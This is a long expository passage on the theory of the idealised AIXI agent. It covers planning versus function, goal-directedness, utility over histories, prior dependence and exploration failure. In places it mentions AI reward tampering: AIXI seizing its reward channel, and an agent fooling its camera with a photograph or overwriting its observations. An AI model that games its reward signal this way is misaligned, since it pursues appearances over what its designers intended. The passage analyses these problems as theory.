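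1. Take the record whose turn it is, with the known returns filled in.
2. For each available action $a$, compute the probability $\psi(z \mid h,a)$ that the mixture gives to each possible return $z$.
3. Average these returns to get the estimate $\hat Q(h,a) = \sum_z z\,\psi(z \mid h,a)$.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\tau$, and otherwise pick an action at random.
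5. Add the action and the new percept to the history.

The agent never forecasts an observation or compares one sequence of future actions with another. Kim and Lee nevertheless proved that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning that with probability one, its value in the true environment eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, their conditions require at most one random action per 1,000 steps, at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps and a period $N$ of at least 104.

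The proof adds up small losses. Suppose that, on every continuation of the history, changing a single action could raise the agent's value by at most 0.01. The agent's total loss against the optimal policy is then at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1, so the agent is nearly optimal over the whole future. The random actions also help here, because they make the predictions accurate on continuations that the agent would otherwise never try.

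The theorem's one substantial assumption, the "grain of truth", is that the mixtures contain the correct predictor of AIQI's returns. But those returns depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on the mixtures. Kim and Lee satisfy the assumption with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that lets programs answer questions about programs like themselves. AIXI can be defined without such an oracle.

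They also proved that AIQI eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest value under the mixture $\xi$, which is AIXI's own criterion. This is the best evidence for regarding AIXI as a standard, since AIQI nearly meets it without using $\xi$ or a search. AIQI is also strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in the true environment, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can have this property for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4.

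Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI that predicts returns by context tree weighting. They compared it with the search-based program of Veness and colleagues on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI played 100,000 steps and the search program 10,000, because choosing each action by search takes far longer. For the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward in all three games. The search program used only 200 samples per step, or 40 in the grid, and it can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. The result therefore reflects how much computation search needs, and gives little evidence about which method plays better when computation is unlimited, as it is for AIXI.

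### Plans as commitments

Philosophers of action reach a similar conclusion from a different meaning of "plan". Their argument is independent of the AIXI literature, and its main texts predate AIXI. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, described intentions as elements of partial plans that organise a person's activities over time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the idea into a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think.

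In their account, a rational agent is committed to what she plans. Once she has decided to attend a meeting, she stops weighing whether to go, works out how to get there, and assumes in her other planning that she will be there. A filter discards options incompatible with her plans before she deliberates about them, and an override lets through the few important enough to make her reconsider a plan. Her plans need to be fairly stable, because a plan that she constantly reconsiders saves no effort. They should also be partial, so that she can decide to buy a book and settle later whether to pay by card.

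Such plans matter because deliberation takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. Bratman and colleagues allowed that an agent without such limits could perhaps compute the best course of action afresh at every instant. AIXI fits that description and doesn't need plans in Bratman's sense, because its environment doesn't change until it acts, however long the calculation would take. It doesn't have such plans either, because its "plan" is neither partial nor stable. It covers every possible percept and is used for only one action.

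Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, shows a limit to this argument. He considers what Bratman called "frictionless deliberators", who deliberate instantly and with full information. They need not settle questions in advance, or even remember what they intended, because they can work out the right step again each time. But they cannot do everything at once, so they still pursue activities that take many steps. To do so rationally, they must believe that they will continue to support the activity until it is finished. The moving-window agent that waits forever for a growing prize fails this requirement. AIXI can do without commitments only if its horizon keeps its later choices consistent with its present ones.

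The argument also doesn't address the other meaning of "planning". Bratman and colleagues describe the planning problem in AI as a search through possible actions for a sequence that achieves a goal. A frictionless deliberator can do any amount of this search. The philosophy of action therefore supports only the narrower claim that AIXI makes no commitments.

### Where the equivalence ends

Someone who thinks that AIXI plans can reply that Self-AIXI and AIQI differ from AIXI because they approach its standard only after long experience, and the theorems give no bound on how long this takes. AIXI takes the Bayes-optimal action from the first step, before it has any record of its own behaviour to learn from.

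In these theorems, an agent's shortfall is also relative to the best policy from the history it has actually reached. If a poor early choice leads irreversibly to a reward of zero, no policy can do better from then on, so the agent's shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal, even though AIXI might have avoided that choice. In environments with traps, two agents can therefore count as equally good in the limit while receiving very different rewards.

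Kim and Lee also prove that AIXI is "self-optimising" and AIQI is not. A self-optimising agent learns to act optimally from a history of someone else's actions if any policy can. In a simplified version of their example, a game lasts several moves. Playing action 1 throughout gives a reward of 1, starting with 1 and then deviating gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.2. The player who produced the history completes the run in only one in ten of the games they start with 1. AIQI learns from this history that starting with 1 gives 0.1 on average, so it starts with a different action. An agent that models the environment can work out that playing 1 throughout gives 1, however rarely the earlier player did it.

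These differences weaken the claim that searching is only one of several ways to arrive at the same actions. They do less to weaken the claim that AIXI is a function. The known alternatives to searching approximate AIXI poorly, but that does not make AIXI itself a procedure.

A separate reply is that Self-AIXI's one-step improvement still looks ahead, so Self-AIXI plans if looking ahead is enough for planning. The value $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ covers the whole discounted future, and Kim and Lee describe Self-AIXI as simulating its self-model interacting with its model of the environment. In the earlier five-step problem, a direct calculation covers the same 1,024 futures as expectimax. The difference is that AIXI takes a maximum over the later actions, while Self-AIXI takes an average weighted by its predictions.

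The search may also have moved into the predictor. Catt and colleagues note that when the candidate policies include all computable ones, the self-model can itself represent policy evaluation and improvement. Predicting an agent that chooses well may require much of the same computation as choosing well. This argument applies less to AIQI because it forecasts no percepts or actions, but its mixtures must also contain a correct predictor of how much reward a nearly optimal agent will receive. The theory does not specify how such a predictor makes its predictions.

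### Must a competent agent contain a model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that seems to count against agents like AIQI. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

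Under these conditions the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is perfect and 0.10 if it achieves half the highest possible success rate.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.35, and the agent will try it 20 times. Before starting, the agent presses a left button if its goal is to reach the state at most $k$ times, or a right button if its goal is to reach it more than $k$ times. An optimal agent chooses right for every $k$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. An observer can infer from this switch alone that the probability is about a third. Richens and colleagues tested the method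 in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem is consistent with the results about AIQI. AIQI has no explicit model, while the theorem concerns information that an observer can recover from a policy. The theorem also applies only to agents that are competent at a large family of goals, and AIQI pursues the single fixed goal of maximizing its reward. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes need not encode any transition probabilities.

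The theorem also doesn't apply directly to AIXI's setting, where the agent sees percepts and not states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that randomize their actions and see only part of the state, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. The goals in this version still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. The result fails if goals refer only to observations, because in a world where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals and know nothing about the states. AIXI's reward is part of its percept, so its objective refers only to observations. Cifuentes left open how much of the world one could recover from such an agent.

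Richens and colleagues point out that, even where the theorem holds, it proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

### Procedure or pattern

The two views of AIXI differ over what "planning" means. In one sense, planning is a procedure in which an agent generates possible courses of action, compares them and acts on the result. Whether an agent plans in this sense depends on the program it runs and can't be determined from its policy alone. Catt and colleagues use "planning" and "search" interchangeably, and they treat exhaustive search as AIXI's method, so they conclude that AIXI plans and Self-AIXI does not. But a function has no method, so someone who regards AIXI as a function can accept their definition of planning and still reject their conclusion about AIXI.

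On the other understanding, planning is a pattern in behaviour, and an agent plans when its present action depends in the right way on what its later actions could achieve. AIXI tries the risky lever with three pulls left but not with one, and a machine that looked up AIXI's choices in a table would do the same. "In the right way" is hard to define. One strict test is whether the agent gives up reward now when, and only when, later opportunities make the sacrifice worthwhile. A looser test, whether an observer could describe the agent as if it were maximising something, is too weak because, as Richens and colleagues note, one can fit a world model and a utility function even to purely random behaviour. AIXI passes the strict test by definition, provided its own mixture is used to evaluate the sacrifice. AIQI would eventually pass it approximately, without ever having compared two courses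 of action.

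## Whether AIXI has goals

Saying that AIXI has goals can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that AIXI maximises a quantity. A stronger claim is that it pursues a goal, as a chess player pursues a win. The strongest is that its goal concerns the outside world, not just what AIXI receives from it.

AIXI's definition is enough to support the weakest claim, whether or not any search takes place. The other two claims need more argument, because any behaviour maximises some function.

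### Maximising is cheap

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gave a construction that works for every deterministic policy. Choose a policy and define a utility function that looks at the history $h$ and the latest action $a$:

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For any given policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 when the agent takes the action the policy would take and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it gets less. A robot that constantly twitches therefore perfectly maximises some utility function, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". If an action can end the interaction early, the utility must stay at 0 after the first departure. Otherwise the agent might depart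 once to keep the interaction going and collect more utility later.

Coherence arguments hold that an agent whose preferences violate expected utility theory can lose things it values for nothing in return. Some people concluded from these arguments that a very intelligent AI would look like a maximiser of expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals. Shah accepted the first conclusion but not the second, because the twitching robot can also be described as maximising expected utility. The robot might even contain an excellent model of the world that doesn't affect its movements.

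This means that the "arg max" in AIXI's equation does not by itself amount to a goal. But AIXI's utility function is a sum of rewards, fixed in advance and short to write down, rather than a function somebody constructed afterwards to fit its behaviour. Shah expected that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple. He nevertheless treated explicit reward maximisers as a separate category, in which he included the worry that AIXI would seize its reward channel.

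### What more a goal requires

In a companion essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah compared two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out each move from the rules, while the other looks it up in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second plays terribly. Shah suggested that an agent has a goal if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve that goal. For this test to work, "following this particular table" must not count as a goal. Shah did not know how to exclude it in theory, and he offered no formal definition of a goal.

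This test can be applied to AIXI even if AIXI is only a function. The table in Shah's example has an entry for each board position but none for a change of rules, whereas AIXI's policy has an entry for every history, including those in which the reward switches from winning to losing. After such a switch, AIXI would presumably keep playing to win until it had learned the new rules from its percepts, and then play to lose. Anyone who knows its mixture could predict both phases by assuming that it aims to collect reward.

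In the same essay, Shah regarded seeking power and resources as a probable consequence of having long-term goals, not as what defines a goal. Searching for the best action is also neither necessary nor sufficient for having a goal. Many people pursue goals although no goal is written into their brains, and the agent that prefers the letter "A" could search through its actions for one that fits this preference.

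Shah also suspected that people sometimes attribute goals to a system only because they don't understand how it works. AIXI is unusual because its definition is completely known but nobody can compute its actions. Asking what would bring the most reward is often the only practical way to predict them.

### Replies to Shah

One reply is that any real agent must have a description far shorter than a full list of its choices. With two possible percepts, a policy for 300 steps has to specify about $2\times10^{90}$ choices, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could build an agent that followed a randomly chosen policy. This reply rules out random policies but not the twitching robot, whose description is very short.

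Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that Shah's argument concerns logical implication, whereas the important question is which behaviour is likely. She also argued that a utility function an observer invents to justify some behaviour is irrelevant if the agent's actual preferences conflict. In one of her examples, a software assistant buys a gym membership for \$5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for \$7, then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays \$6 for a membership whose extra classes it cannot attend. If the assistant really wants a good membership and low costs, but weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change, and so do its makers, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

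Grace thinks that such changes will usually make an agent more goal-directed, because an agent that works against itself achieves less. She does not conclude that advanced AI will have goals, because this pressure may be weak and may not affect something with no preferences at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that the arguments suggest some pressure towards goals in systems that are already slightly goal-directed.

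This reply does not refute Shah's logical point, and Grace agrees that a coherent agent without recognisable goals is possible. Her argument is about how agents change, whereas AIXI's objective never changes, but her insistence on looking at the preferences that produce behaviour still applies to AIXI. That is hard to do if AIXI is only a function, with no inner workings to inspect. One can still ask whether a goal explains its behaviour better than a plain rule does.

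### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal that it pursues more or less rationally. The observer starts with even odds, then applies Bayes' rule to the system's behaviour:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

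Here $M_g$ is the average probability of the observed actions under the candidate goals, and $M_d$ is their average probability under the candidate rules. Both averages are weighted by the observer's prior.

The experiment used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about $3\times10^{14}$ deterministic rules. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route to it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description gave its moves about 940 times the probability that the device description did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was favoured by more than 200 million to one. The triangle could count as an agent even when its route was inefficient. It once took 66 steps to reach the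 blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, and the agent description was still favoured by almost 100,000 to one.

The test is a partial answer to Shah. His utility function has to spell out the whole policy, so the goal is at least as complicated as the policy it was meant to replace. An observer who gives complicated goals less weight therefore has no reason to prefer the goal as an explanation.

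The test also doesn't require any search. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose neural network can play at a high level by reacting to the board without looking ahead. A description of the network as a device is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Under this test, we can decide whether AIXI has a goal without first settling whether it plans.

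AIXI would probably count as an agent, but only when judged over a long and varied history. In the earlier example with two levers and three pulls, its behaviour fits the rule "try the risky lever and keep pulling it if it gives a reward", which is as simple as any goal that would explain the same behaviour. But no computable rule reproduces AIXI's choices in every environment, while the goal of maximising expected reward under the mixture explains all of them.

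The verdict also depends on the observer. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description was more probable until Orseau and colleagues added agents that can switch goals, which made the agent description much more probable. If the observer uses a universal prior over rules, some of those rules are programs that simulate agents, so the device description of an agent never needs to be longer than such a program. A prior that also penalises long computations weakens this effect, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the goal description isn't penalised for the computation needed to find the best action. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. They present the result as a subjective probability, and it is best read as a measure of how useful it is to describe something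 as having a goal.

### Reward as an input

Both Shah's criterion and the agents-and-devices test support saying that AIXI has the goal of receiving reward. That goal need not be about the world, because reward is part of the percept. Two programs that print the same percepts in response to the same actions give the same reward, even if they describe very different worlds. A later section covers whether AIXI would therefore interfere with the source of its reward.

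The online essay *Universal agents and utility functions* compares AIXI to an agent that maximises the height of bars on a screen but cannot connect them to any pattern in the environment. AIXI can, however, learn that winning at chess makes the bars rise, because programs in which wins produce reward will predict its percepts well. It would then value winning only as a means to raise the bars.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) replaces the reward with a utility function, which the agent applies to its whole history of actions and observations. The agent computes the utility itself, whereas a reward arrives from outside. AIXI is the special case in which the utility is the discounted sum of the rewards in the history. Dewey also proposed agents that are uncertain which utility function is right and treat the history as evidence about it.

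A utility function over histories can still reward appearances. Suppose an agent is meant to keep a plant alive in a room it sees only through a camera, and its utility is the number of images that show a green plant. A photograph of a green plant in front of the lens would earn as much utility as a living plant. The designer can subtract utility for putting up photographs, since actions are part of the history. But the agent would exploit any gap in such penalties, as Alex Mennen (2012) observed in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*.

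### Utility over modelled worlds

Mennen's alternative was to let utility depend on the program that runs the world. In the AIXI equation, the reward total stands outside the sum over programs. Mennen moved it inside and replaced it with a function $U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)$, which evaluates everything that happens when the agent takes these actions in program $q$:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

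A program in which a plant is alive can now receive a different utility from one in which the plant is dead behind a photograph, even if both output the same images.

For a finite lifetime, this agent also has a utility function over histories. Let $\bar U$ be the average of $U$ over the programs that fit a complete history, using their weights after that history. The sum above then equals $\xi(e_1\ldots e_m\parallel a_1\ldots a_m)\,\bar U$, so maximising $U$ over programs and maximising $\bar U$ over histories lead to the same actions. If $U$ is 1 when the plant lives and 0 when it dies, $\bar U$ is the probability, given the history, that the plant lived. A history in which the agent itself put up a photograph would get little credit for the green images that followed. A utility function therefore concerns the world by using the agent's beliefs to interpret the history, which AIXI's sum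 of rewards does not do.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, worked out a more practical version. His agent first learns the single most probable model of its environment, then computes the expected utility of the hidden states in that model. In his example, the hidden state consists of three yes-or-no variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and it earns 1 whenever its action matches $r$. It can also overwrite its observations, but Hibbard proved that it does not. If it leaves them alone, it can match $r$ every time, because $r$ always equals the previous value of $s$. If it overwrites them, it has to predict $s$ from a rule that fails 1 per cent of the time, so its accuracy falls to 99 per cent, then to 98, and eventually towards 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

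The incentive to observe comes from the world's unpredictability. Hibbard noted that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would have no further use for observations. He argued from examples and did not prove a result for a broad class of agents. The agent's designer must also know enough about the environment to describe in advance what the utility function should measure. A utility function such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's learned model has parts that match John Smith and his health.

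That condition is hard to meet in AIXI's case. The online discussion *Save the princess* raises the objection that if the environment is at least as computationally complex as the agent, the mixture contains no simulation of the environment's true state. The programs may still predict percepts well, but the utility function has no true state to evaluate. Cole Wyeth's essay *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* (2025) identifies a related problem even for good models. A program that only has to predict the agent's percepts can skip computing anything the agent never perceives. A utility function that searches such a program for people might not find them, even though the program is an approximately correct model of a world that contains them.

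### Which utility functions AIXI can take

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter generalised AIXI so that percepts need not include rewards and the agent maximises the expected value of a utility function over histories. Special cases include Mennen's proposal and Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because they value surprise for its own sake. The main condition is that the utility function is continuous, meaning that the utilities of two histories become arbitrarily close as the histories agree on more and more of their opening steps.

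A discounted sum of rewards meets this condition. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, two histories that agree for the first 100 steps can differ in normalised value by at most 0.00003. Without discounting, the growing prize from earlier has no best policy, and it fails the condition. Waiting forever has a utility of 0, while waiting 1,000 steps and then taking the prize has a utility of about 0.999, even though the two histories agree for those steps.

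A continuous utility function guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but continuity isn't necessary. A utility function that is 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 otherwise is discontinuous, yet pressing the button immediately is optimal. Mennen, who had proposed a similar condition in 2012, also suggested a way to do without it, in which the agent picks a policy whose expected utility is within some tiny $\varepsilon$ of the supremum and follows it for the rest of its life.

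This shows that AIXI's mathematics does not depend on reward, but it doesn't show which utility function a designer should write. In a note on the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth does not expect a safe and useful one to be easy to find.

### Histories that stop

A general utility function also brings back the problem of missing probability, because the agent must value histories that some programs leave unfinished. If the missing probability is interpreted as death, the designer assigns a utility to the finite history itself. If it is interpreted as ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which assumes the worst continuation.

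The two readings agree when rewards are never negative and zero is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. They differ when rewards can be negative. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0, and their weights add up to 1. Action 1 leads to a reward of −0.5 at every step. Action 2 leads to the same stream of rewards with probability one half, and the other half of the probability goes to programs that print nothing. The last column of the table shows the values after adding 1 to every reward, which makes action 1 worth 0.5.

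| Treatment of the missing half | Value of action 2, rewards from −1 to 0 | Value of action 2, rewards from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with nothing afterwards | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rescaling, as Solomonoff proposed | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The death reading favours action 2 when rewards are negative, as though the agent sought death, and action 1 when they are positive. Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it reverses them. The worst-case rule favours action 1 in both cases, and rescaling makes the agent indifferent in both.

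Wyeth argues in an essay that missing probability is a poor match for death. The mixture is most likely to produce no further percept after histories with a short description, and many of those have nothing to do with danger. AIXI could also expect its machine to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. It might predict blank input from broken sensors, or a world that continues but no longer responds to its actions.

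The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. For a suitable utility function, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below by running longer and longer. Under the death reading, this approximation can fail, for example when some rewards are negative.

The pessimism is harder to justify. Wyeth and Hutter say that treating missing probability as ignorance is not in itself a reason to expect the worst, and Wyeth writes in an essay that there is no obvious philosophical reason to do so either. One reader of the essay replied that an agent cannot optimise what it knows nothing about, so it will probably get worse results there than where it can act effectively. That is a reason to expect mediocre results, which would still be far better than the worst possible continuation.

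## How far AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior

The universal prior depends on the universal Turing machine $U$, which serves as the programming language for AIXI's hypotheses, so each choice of $U$ gives a different agent. The question of what AIXI would do has a single answer only if this choice makes little difference.

The prior depends on the choice of programming language, but this choice makes little difference to prediction in the long run. Changing the language lengthens any program by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is fixed. By the bound given earlier, a 100-bit translator adds at most about 140 mistakes over an infinite computable sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent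 sees only what follows from the action it took.

### A belief the agent never tests

Suppose an agent can stay or leave. Staying gives a reward of 0.2 per step. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that leaving gives a reward of 0 at every later step, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it gives a reward of 1 at every later step. On the normalised scale, leaving is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and staying is worth 0.2, so the agent stays.

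The agent faces the same calculation at the next step. Both hypotheses predicted a reward of 0.2 with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at nine to one, however many steps pass. If leaving would in fact give a reward of 1 per step, the agent receives 0.8 less than it could at every step for as long as it runs, even though all its reward predictions are correct.

A more patient agent would still stay. In the two-lever example, a failed experiment lost the agent half a point, which it could make up over a long enough future. Here a failed experiment loses all future reward, so the comparison under any discount is 0.1 for leaving against 0.2 for staying. The agent would leave only if staying gave less than 0.1.

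Staying need not be a mistake, since anyone with good grounds for odds of nine to one would stay too. But a universal prior can assign such odds without any grounds for them.

### How to build a bad universal prior

Leike and Hutter's construction works for any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. Start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ does for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, every reward is zero. Then mix the two:

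$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture is still universal, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. The two weights sum to less than one, which the definition allows. Rescaled to sum to one, they are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability, so their weights in the mixture don't change. Departing from $\pi$ yields no reward under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value under the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. As long as the value of continuing with $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above $\varepsilon$, $\pi$'s action is the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The staying example has the same structure, with "always stay" as the policy and $\varepsilon = 1/9$.

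Such a prior can be close to an ordinary one by the usual measure, which is the number of extra bits needed to translate programs from the original language into the new one. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the translation takes only about 10 extra bits. A predictor would make at most about 14 extra mistakes as a result, whereas AIXI may follow $\pi$ forever.

Leike and Hutter give a case in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. Suppose a policy $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. But AIXI succeeds at this task if it cares only about the next reward, because a threat about later rewards has no effect on it.

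They also constructed an "indifference prior" for agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and two actions. Their machine swaps the two actions at the steps marked by the first $m$ bits of each program. All patterns of swaps have the same weight, so both actions lead to the same mixture of percepts. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This prior is easier to dismiss, since its machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and the construction fails if the lifetime grows.

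### The intelligence measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy is its value in every computable environment, averaged with the weights of the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

The values are taken at the start of the agent's life. AIXI has the highest possible score because it is Bayes-optimal. An agent that minimises expected reward under the same mixture has the lowest. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the average includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0.

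A computable policy can score arbitrarily close to AIXI by storing AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps in a table. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps account for 99 per cent of the total weight, so a table covering them scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Any finite table is a computable policy, even though no program can compute this table's entries in general.

AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if the measure and the agent use the same prior. Leike and Hutter proved that some versions of AIXI score almost as low as possible. The proof takes a computable policy whose score under $\xi$ is close to the minimum and builds a dogmatic prior around it. Under this prior, AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. That reward is positive after every history, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes AIXI follow the policy for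 any chosen number of steps. Because of discounting, the remaining steps have little effect on the score.

AIXI can also be made to score badly by keeping the agent fixed and changing the measure used to score it. For any version of AIXI, the new measure can put a weight of 0.99 on an environment where that version's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, and spread the remaining 0.01 over the usual mixture. That version then scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

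Any computable policy can have an intelligence score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum under a suitable universal prior. Under one such prior, even a policy of doing nothing scores this well. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of $U$.

### Pareto optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever universal prior it uses. A policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this guarantees little about how well an agent does in any particular environment. For example, an agent that starts with knowledge of roads would drive a car on Earth far better than AIXI would.

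Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one, the two policies would have to choose different actions after some history. But there is an environment that produces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and reward 0 forever otherwise. $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program needs only one finite history and one action.

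An agent that always stays is Pareto optimal, and so is one that always leaves or one that acts at random. Pareto optimality therefore can't distinguish a good version of AIXI from a bad one.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding standard and does not refer to a prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two forms. The strong form requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to go to zero in every computable environment. The weak form requires only the average of this gap over time to go to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

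Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak form. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his result holds for every universal prior, not just dogmatic ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof. In one environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, while an exploratory action starts a period without reward that lasts for almost all of the agent's horizon. Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often. Its true value would be close to zero each time it explored, and since it learns to predict the value of its own policy, its expected value at those times would have to approach zero too. But the true environment's weight in the mixture never falls, and the safe action always has a value of 1/2 in that environment. AIXI's expected value therefore can't fall below half that weight, which is a contradiction.

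AIXI must therefore stop exploring at some step. Another computable environment is identical up to that step, but exploring afterwards leads to a reward of 1. AIXI remains 1/2 below the optimum forever in that environment. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of the calculation. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the change never happening and spreads the rest over all values of $i$, with 1/4 on $i = 0$. Its discount factor is 0.9.

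Trying action 1 once at the start, and keeping to it if it pays, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. That is more than 0.5, so the agent has to explore early on. Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the change never comes is then 102/103, and a further attempt is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455$$

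The agent never tries again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 would already have been enough to make it stop trying. If the change comes at step 150, the agent misses out on half a point per step from then on.

This prior is not perverse. Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), accepts in its abstract that AIXI can be suboptimal in this sense but maintains that its behaviour is still the most rational. AIXI fails to be asymptotically optimal whatever its prior, but the prior determines when it stops exploring and what it misses.

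### Repairing the lack of exploration

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that uses AIXI's beliefs but chooses actions differently. The agent draws one environment at random, with each environment's probability equal to its current weight. It follows that environment's best policy for one horizon, then updates the weights and draws again. The method goes back to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials.

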